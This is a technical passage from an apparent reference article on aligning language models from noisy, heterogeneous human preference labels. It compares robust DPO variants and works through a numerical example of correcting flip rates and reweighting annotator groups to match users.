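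Tuning $\beta$ and the training length as carefully for plain DPO as for the other methods could separate these explanations. If Dr. DPO then lost its lead on unflipped labels but kept a lead on flipped ones, that would be good evidence that it is robust to noise.

### Method by problem

The table combines these results with the experiments and calculations in the earlier sections. "Measured" means at least one experiment tested the combination, and the result is relative to DPO unless the cell names another comparison. "Argued" means the expected effect follows from the method's formula or design, but none of the studies discussed here tested it directly. "Untested" means there is no test or clear argument. Patterned flips are flips that depend on the pair, including targeted ones.

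| Method | Random flips | Patterned flips | People who differ | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | Measured: mixed | Untested | Argued: hedges without telling users apart | Measured: worse on new safety prompts |
| rDPO | Measured: from no gain to the best result | Measured: often worse | Argued: erases a minority if the assumed flip rate is too high | Measured: better on new safety prompts |
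| FA-DPO | Untested | Measured: better if errors follow the features it uses | Argued: can mistake a dispute over length for errors | Argued: no protection |
| Dr. DPO | Measured: better on language models, worse on a log-linear policy | Measured: mixed, and very poor on targeted flips | Argued: erases the minority at the default temperature | Measured: worse on emotion texts, better on new safety prompts |
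| SymPO | Measured: better | Argued: fails where most labels are wrong | Argued: erases the minority | Argued: exaggerates the training majority |
| KLDPO | Measured: worse | Measured: better, by staying near the reference | Argued: hedges without telling users apart | Measured: mixed |
| WDPO | Measured: worse | Measured: better, by staying near the reference | Argued: hedges without telling users apart | Measured: depends on the base model |
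| DPO-PRO | Measured: no clear gain at 30%, some at 60% | Untested | Argued: hedges without telling users apart | Argued: hedges without knowing the direction |
| TPO | Measured: usually better | Measured: best of those compared at high flip rates | Argued: hedges within each group | Measured: better |
| CompassDPO | Measured: better | Untested | Argued: partly reverses minority choices | Measured: better on new safety prompts |
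| PORT | Measured: better | Measured: better when errors fall on close pairs | Untested | Untested |
| Corrected DPO | Argued: reduces to DPO | Argued: can mistake carelessness for weak preferences | Measured: better average reward in simulation | Untested |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Argued: can treat mistakes as a group | Untested | Measured: helps the smaller group | Argued: copes with a new mix of known groups |
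| Group Robust Preference Optimization | Argued: a noisy group can dominate training | Argued: worse if errors concentrate in one group | Measured: raises the lowest accuracy among countries | Measured: little change for the worst-served cluster |
| P-GRPO | Untested | Untested | Measured: better than training without groups | Argued: relies on stable preferences |

In the table, no method built for label noise or distribution shift has a measured result on differing preferences, and no method built for differing preferences has one on flipped labels. The warnings that minority preferences will be erased rest on calculations that assume unlimited labels, so the loss to a minority could be much smaller in practice.

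### What the tests leave out

A flip rate of 0% in these studies means only that the researchers added no errors. If 10% of the Reddit labels were already wrong, flipping 30% at random would bring the total to 34%. rDPO, set to correct for a 30% flip rate, would reproduce the policy learned from the flawed original labels and score very well. That score would show that rDPO can undo added noise, but not that people want its answers.

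Jian and Yang's tests have the opposite weakness because they simulate preferences with a reward model. The model applies one rule consistently, so there is a definite right answer, but nobody gets tired, misreads a question or disagrees about what the rule should be. The safety studies train on human comparisons but use automated judges to evaluate the results. Scores from a judge with a single standard don't show when one group of users likes an answer and another doesn't.

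The four studies are also limited by scale, since none of their models has more than 8 billion parameters and Yang, Xu and Lai's main result comes from 384 weights. Larger models may learn the general pattern from fewer examples, which would help methods that look for labels that don't fit the pattern, but they can also memorise more wrong labels. The studies don't show which effect is stronger.

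Above all, none of the four studies reports separate scores for annotators who want different things. A direct test would record who made each comparison, ask each person some questions twice, train every method on the same labels, and test it on each person's held-out choices. Researchers could also flip some labels and change the mix of people between training and testing, so that one dataset contained all three problems. They could then see whether a method that removes more errors also removes more of the minority's real choices.

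## Choosing a treatment when the problems occur together

Most real datasets probably contain mistakes, differing tastes and some mismatch with deployment, so a developer has to decide which to deal with first. The simplest starting point is the rule from Saravanan and colleagues, described earlier, which uses the share of responses without a preference, $\alpha$, and persistent disagreement, $\tau$, to choose between asking again, personalising and denoising. When everyone has a firm preference, the threshold of 0.15 that their simulation used for $\tau$ corresponds to a minority of about 4%, so in practice the choice of threshold depends on whether a minority of that size is worth serving separately.

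The rule picks one treatment per question, although people can both differ and make mistakes on the same question. It also leaves out deployment.

### A working order

The following order extends the rule to mixtures and to shift. The extension is this reference's own, and nobody has tested it.

1. Look for ambiguous prompts and ties. If many people report no preference, rewrite the prompt or the instructions, or record a tie.
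2. Estimate the error rate within each group of annotators, using items with known answers.
3. Estimate lasting differences from repeated questions, and adjust the result for the errors found in step 2.
4. Compare the annotators and their data with deployment.
5. Choose whom the model should serve, and only then choose a training method.

Fixing ambiguous instructions comes first because consistent misreadings of them inflate $\tau$. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement caused by unclear guidelines or inattention as noise, which a team can usually resolve by fixing the task. It recommends keeping disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences.

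Label errors should be accounted for before differing preferences are assessed, because flipped labels shrink $\tau$. Suppose repeated questions give a $\tau$ of 0.12, just below the threshold of 0.15, and 25% of labels are wrong. Dividing 0.12 by $(1-2\times0.25)^2$ to correct for the errors gives 0.48, which is above the threshold, so the right decision is to personalise, not to denoise.

*BayesJudge* (2026), a method for evaluating models with human and AI judges, can be used when known answers aren't available. It estimates ties, each judge's errors and the effect of presentation order together, but it assumes that a judge's pattern of errors stays the same throughout the evaluation, which is doubtful for people who get tired. NUTMEG, described earlier, estimates errors within groups but requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

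### A mixed case, worked through

Suppose 80% of annotators belong to group A and 20% to group B. On a typical pair, 90% of group A and 10% of group B firmly prefer the short answer, and everyone reverses 10% of their labels by mistake. The true share of annotators who prefer the short answer is 74%, but mistakes lower the recorded share to $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.74 = 69.2\%$, which is almost the same split as in worlds A, B and C.

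The developer finds nothing in step 1, because nobody is indifferent. In step 2, both groups mislabel 10% of the items with known answers. In step 3, two people disagree 43% of the time and one person contradicts themselves 18% of the time. The measured $\tau$ is therefore 0.49, or 0.77 after adjusting for flips, far above the threshold. In step 4, the developer learns that 40% of users resemble group A and 60% group B.

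| Calculation | Information it uses | Share preferring the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Count all labels | The labels alone | 69.2% |
| Correct the total for flips | The flip rate | $(0.692-0.1)/0.8 = 74\%$ |
| Count labels by group | Each annotator's group | 82% in A, 18% in B |
| Correct within groups | The flip rate in each group | 90% in A, 10% in B |
| Reweight to match users | The mix of users | $0.4\times0.9 + 0.6\times0.1 = 42\%$ |

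The 74% figure is correct for the annotators, but only 42% of users prefer the short answer. Most users prefer the long one, so it should be the default.

The reweighting follows a standard method from survey research, which *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) adapts to annotators. Each group's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the annotators, which gives 0.5 for group A and 3 for group B. PAIR then copies annotators' labels in these proportions. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it depends heavily on a few people. With these weights, 1,000 labels give about the same precision as 500 unweighted ones. The final estimate of 42% would have a standard error of about 2 points, not counting any uncertainty about the flip rate or the mix of users.

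Without a measured flip rate, the developer has to guess. A guess of 0.3 on the pooled data gives $(0.692-0.3)/0.4 = 98\%$, which looks like near-unanimity. The same guess applied within groups gives 130% for A and −30% for B, which are impossible, so splitting the labels by group reveals a mistake that isn't visible in the pooled data. A flip rate common to both groups can't be higher than 18%, the smaller recorded share.

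A developer who doesn't know the groups has nothing to reweight and stays at 74% unless users supply labels themselves. Knowing the groups but not the mix of users also leaves the developer at 74%. Methods that use only the pooled labels keep the wrong default, whether they exaggerate the recorded majority, like Dr. DPO, or shrink it, like KLDPO.

Because both groups make mistakes at the same rate here, the developer could also reweight first and correct afterwards, but that fails if the rates differ. Suppose group A flips 5% of its labels and group B flips 30%, perhaps because group B is working in a second language. The average is still 10%. Correcting the pooled labels for 10% gives 82% instead of 74%, and reweighting before correcting for 10% gives 56% instead of 42%. To recover the right figures, the developer has to correct each group's labels separately, using that group's own error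 rate.

Weighting annotators by reliability is risky for the same reason. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest scoring how consistent each annotator is over time, under rewording, when the answer order is swapped, and across related questions, then multiplying the loss on that annotator's labels by the combined score. With uneven errors, weights proportional to $1-2\varepsilon$ would cut group B's influence from 20% to 10%. A developer who uses such weights should then restore each group's total weight.

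Step 5 requires deciding how to treat users who prefer different answers, which no estimate can settle. Always giving the long answer satisfies 58% of users but only 10% of group A. If the model can distinguish the groups, giving each group the answer it usually prefers satisfies 90% of users in both. If it can't, and the developer wants to protect the worse-served group, giving each answer half the time satisfies 50% of each group.

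### Methods that treat more than one problem

Jian and Yang's TPO has a separate ambiguity set for groups, prompts and labels, but most other methods combine only two of the problems.

There is evidence from real annotators for reweighting people who differ. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used the kind of lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies. They started from 57,750 PRISM comparisons by 1,394 people and set targets to match US adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education. One version of their method trained only on comparisons from a panel of 145 people, drawn by lottery to meet these targets. The other used everyone's comparisons and weighted each person by their chance of being drawn. GPT-5.2 then ranked the trained models' answers by how well they followed a 75-clause constitution, based on rules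 that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the weighted version beat ordinary DPO in 52.0% of comparisons and the panel version beat it in 61.8%. This gap is odd because the paper proves that the weighted objective equals the average of the panel objective over all possible panels. The researchers trained on a single panel, so luck may have played a part. The panel version's longer training per example doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the ranking held when they shortened that training. Unlike ordinary DPO, both versions also removed the extra influence of people who had made many comparisons, so even the 2-point gain might not come from matching the population. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States.

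In *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) instead make the reward depend on an annotator's characteristics, such as age or education. When these characteristics are unavailable in deployment, their method, LoCo-RLHF, uses a cautious estimate of the rewards to choose the best answers for the expected mix of users, so it needs the same information as the reweighting step above. Their motivating example is feedback from college students for a product that preschoolers will use, but their main simulations varied how unevenly the data covered different answers, not who gave the feedback. Their test on PersonalLLM, a personalisation benchmark, used simulated users and described each answer by its scores from ten reward models. LoCo-RLHF came closer to the best policy than the two alternatives in both the simulations and the PersonalLLM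 test.

A model can also learn about unfamiliar users by asking them questions. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) tested this on simulated robot-arm and driving tasks, with 30 questions for each new user whose behaviour was absent from training. A version trained without annotator identities predicted these users' choices better than Variational Preference Learning, which was trained with them. This result is consistent with the limits on anonymous labels, because each set of 30 answers comes from one known user.

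Correcting for errors is harder when annotators' tastes also differ. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the true label of each pair and the reliability of each annotator together, then gives less reliable labels less influence on the model. It uses two datasets, MultiPref, which identifies annotators, and HelpSteer2, where an annotation's position in the list has to stand in for the annotator. The method assumes one true preference per pair. In the mixed case, group A would agree with this assumed preference 82% of the time and group B 18%, so group B would look less reliable than people who click at random, even though both groups are equally careful.

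*PrefMoE* (2026) avoids assuming a single true preference by giving the reward model several specialised experts and a router that decides how much each contributes. The researchers varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 on simulated control tasks, and separately flipped some labels. They report that the benefit grew with the diversity of the annotators. But larger pools also had more natural label noise, so varying the pool size doesn't show whether the experts were handling diversity or noise.

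*PLC-DPO* (2026) handles both wrong labels and ties by reversing some labels and treating other pairs as having no preferred response. This is better than forcing every doubtful pair to have a winner. But if the method compares labels with one shared pattern of preferences, it could still reverse labels that accurately reflect a minority's consistent preferences.

In image classification, a method designed to handle distribution shift can do much worse when labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports results on Waterbirds, a test of identifying the type of bird in a picture whose background can mislead. A method that trains for the group where the model does worst scored 90.6% on that group with clean labels, but only 52.2% when 30% of labels were flipped at random. A method that corrects labels using similar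 examples held up better, but became unreliable when the errors were concentrated in minority groups.

A small, clean target set may prevent much of this damage. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) weights training examples by how much they help on a carefully labelled set with known groups. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers corrupted up to 40% of the labels, because almost all mislabelled minority examples ended up with weights near zero. The paper recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of the target set. The theory is less developed. Cao and Li (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, prove guarantees under both arbitrary label errors and group shift, but only for a single artificial neuron.

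*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a trusted set to language models. It uses many labels from an AI judge and a few from people. Because the judge can also label the human-labelled pairs, its average error on them can be used to correct its labels on the rest. For example, the judge might favour the short answer on 60% of all pairs, and on 61% of the trusted pairs, where people favour it 72% of the time. The corrected share is then $60 + (72-61) = 71\%$. This correction does not assume that labels are flipped uniformly.

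With few human labels, this correction is itself unreliable, so the method applies only part of it. In the limit of unlimited AI labels, the best fraction is

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the bias that the AI labels introduce into the training gradient, $n$ is the number of human labels, and $S$ measures the variation in the human signal that the AI labels can't predict. A large bias or a large trusted set calls for nearly the full correction. The method outperformed earlier ways of mixing the two kinds of label in tests that included DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It assumes that the trusted pairs and the rest come from the same distribution. If users labelled the trusted pairs, the correction would aim at users' preferences, but it still wouldn't cover new kinds of prompts.

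### Judging the result

Accuracy on held-out training labels can favour the wrong model. The table compares three policies in the mixed case, with equal flip rates.

| Test | Always short | Always long | Each group's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training labels | 69% | 31% | 82% |
| Audited labels, all annotators | 74% | 26% | 90% |
| Audited labels, group A | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Audited labels, group B | 10% | 90% | 90% |
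| Fresh labels from users, 10% flipped | 44% | 56% | 82% |

If the developer must pick a single default, only the last row reveals that it should be the long answer. An evaluation should therefore cover several things:

- Results for each group as well as the average, on choices that the group's own members made.
- Audited labels, for which someone has checked the facts, clarified the instructions and asked the annotator again. A random sample is essential, because auditing only the labels that the model contradicts would overstate the error rate.
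- Fresh comparisons from deployment, on the current model's answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting these from users themselves and estimating the quality of each user's labels.
- Plain DPO, tuned as carefully as the method under test.
- The same analysis under other plausible flip rates, user mixes and radii.

With about 240 fresh labels, the users' recorded 43.6% would be two standard errors below an even split. Asking about 100 users which group they belong to would give the estimated mix of groups the same margin, but only if each group's preferences are the same among users as among annotators.

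The next table shows how the estimated share preferring the short answer depends on two assumptions.

| Group A's share of users | Flip rate 0 | Flip rate 0.10 | Flip rate 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69% | 74% | 80% |
| 60% | 56% | 58% | 60% |
| 40% | 44% | 42% | 40% |
| 20% | 31% | 26% | 20% |

The default changes when group A falls below half of users, whatever the flip rate. For this decision, a developer with money for one more measurement should measure the mix of users. The flip rate would matter more if the groups made errors at different rates, or if the developer wanted to know how strongly users favor one response overall.

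Robust methods need a similar table, with the radius in place of the user mix. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) gives an example to follow, training DPO-PRO at several radii under flip rates of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The table should also name the ambiguity set, because the choice of set matters as well as the radius (*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the mixed case, a set that lets 40 percentage points of weight move from group A to group B contains the real users, while a set that only alters prompts doesn't contain them at any radius.

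### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

A corrected share above 100% or below zero means the assumed flip rate is too high for those labels. Automated estimates can be this high. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used an error-detection tool on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset and flagged 39% of the labels as potentially noisy. Using that figure as the flip rate in the mixed case would give a corrected share of 137%.

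Suspected errors that come mainly from one group, or that people repeat when asked again, are probably preferences or shared misunderstandings. In the mixed case, group B makes up a fifth of the annotators but supplies 53% of the labels for the long answer. Only 24% of all labels for the long answer are mistakes. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generators, acknowledges that minority labels mix mistakes with subjective views, but its method reduces the influence of both.

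When the tuned flip rate is far above the audited one, the noise correction may be amplifying the majority's preferences. For example, a flip rate of 0.3 might give the best validation accuracy even though annotators get only 10% of the items with known answers wrong. But those items may be easier than the rest, which would make the audited rate too low, so the developer should audit some difficult pairs before deciding.

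Knowing which group a person belongs to should help predict their held-out choices. If it doesn't, the differences between groups may be due to chance, and a personalised model would learn labelling mistakes as if they were preferences.

If annotators and users from the same group still disagree about the same pairs after reweighting, the mix of groups isn't the whole problem, and the developer needs new labels from users.
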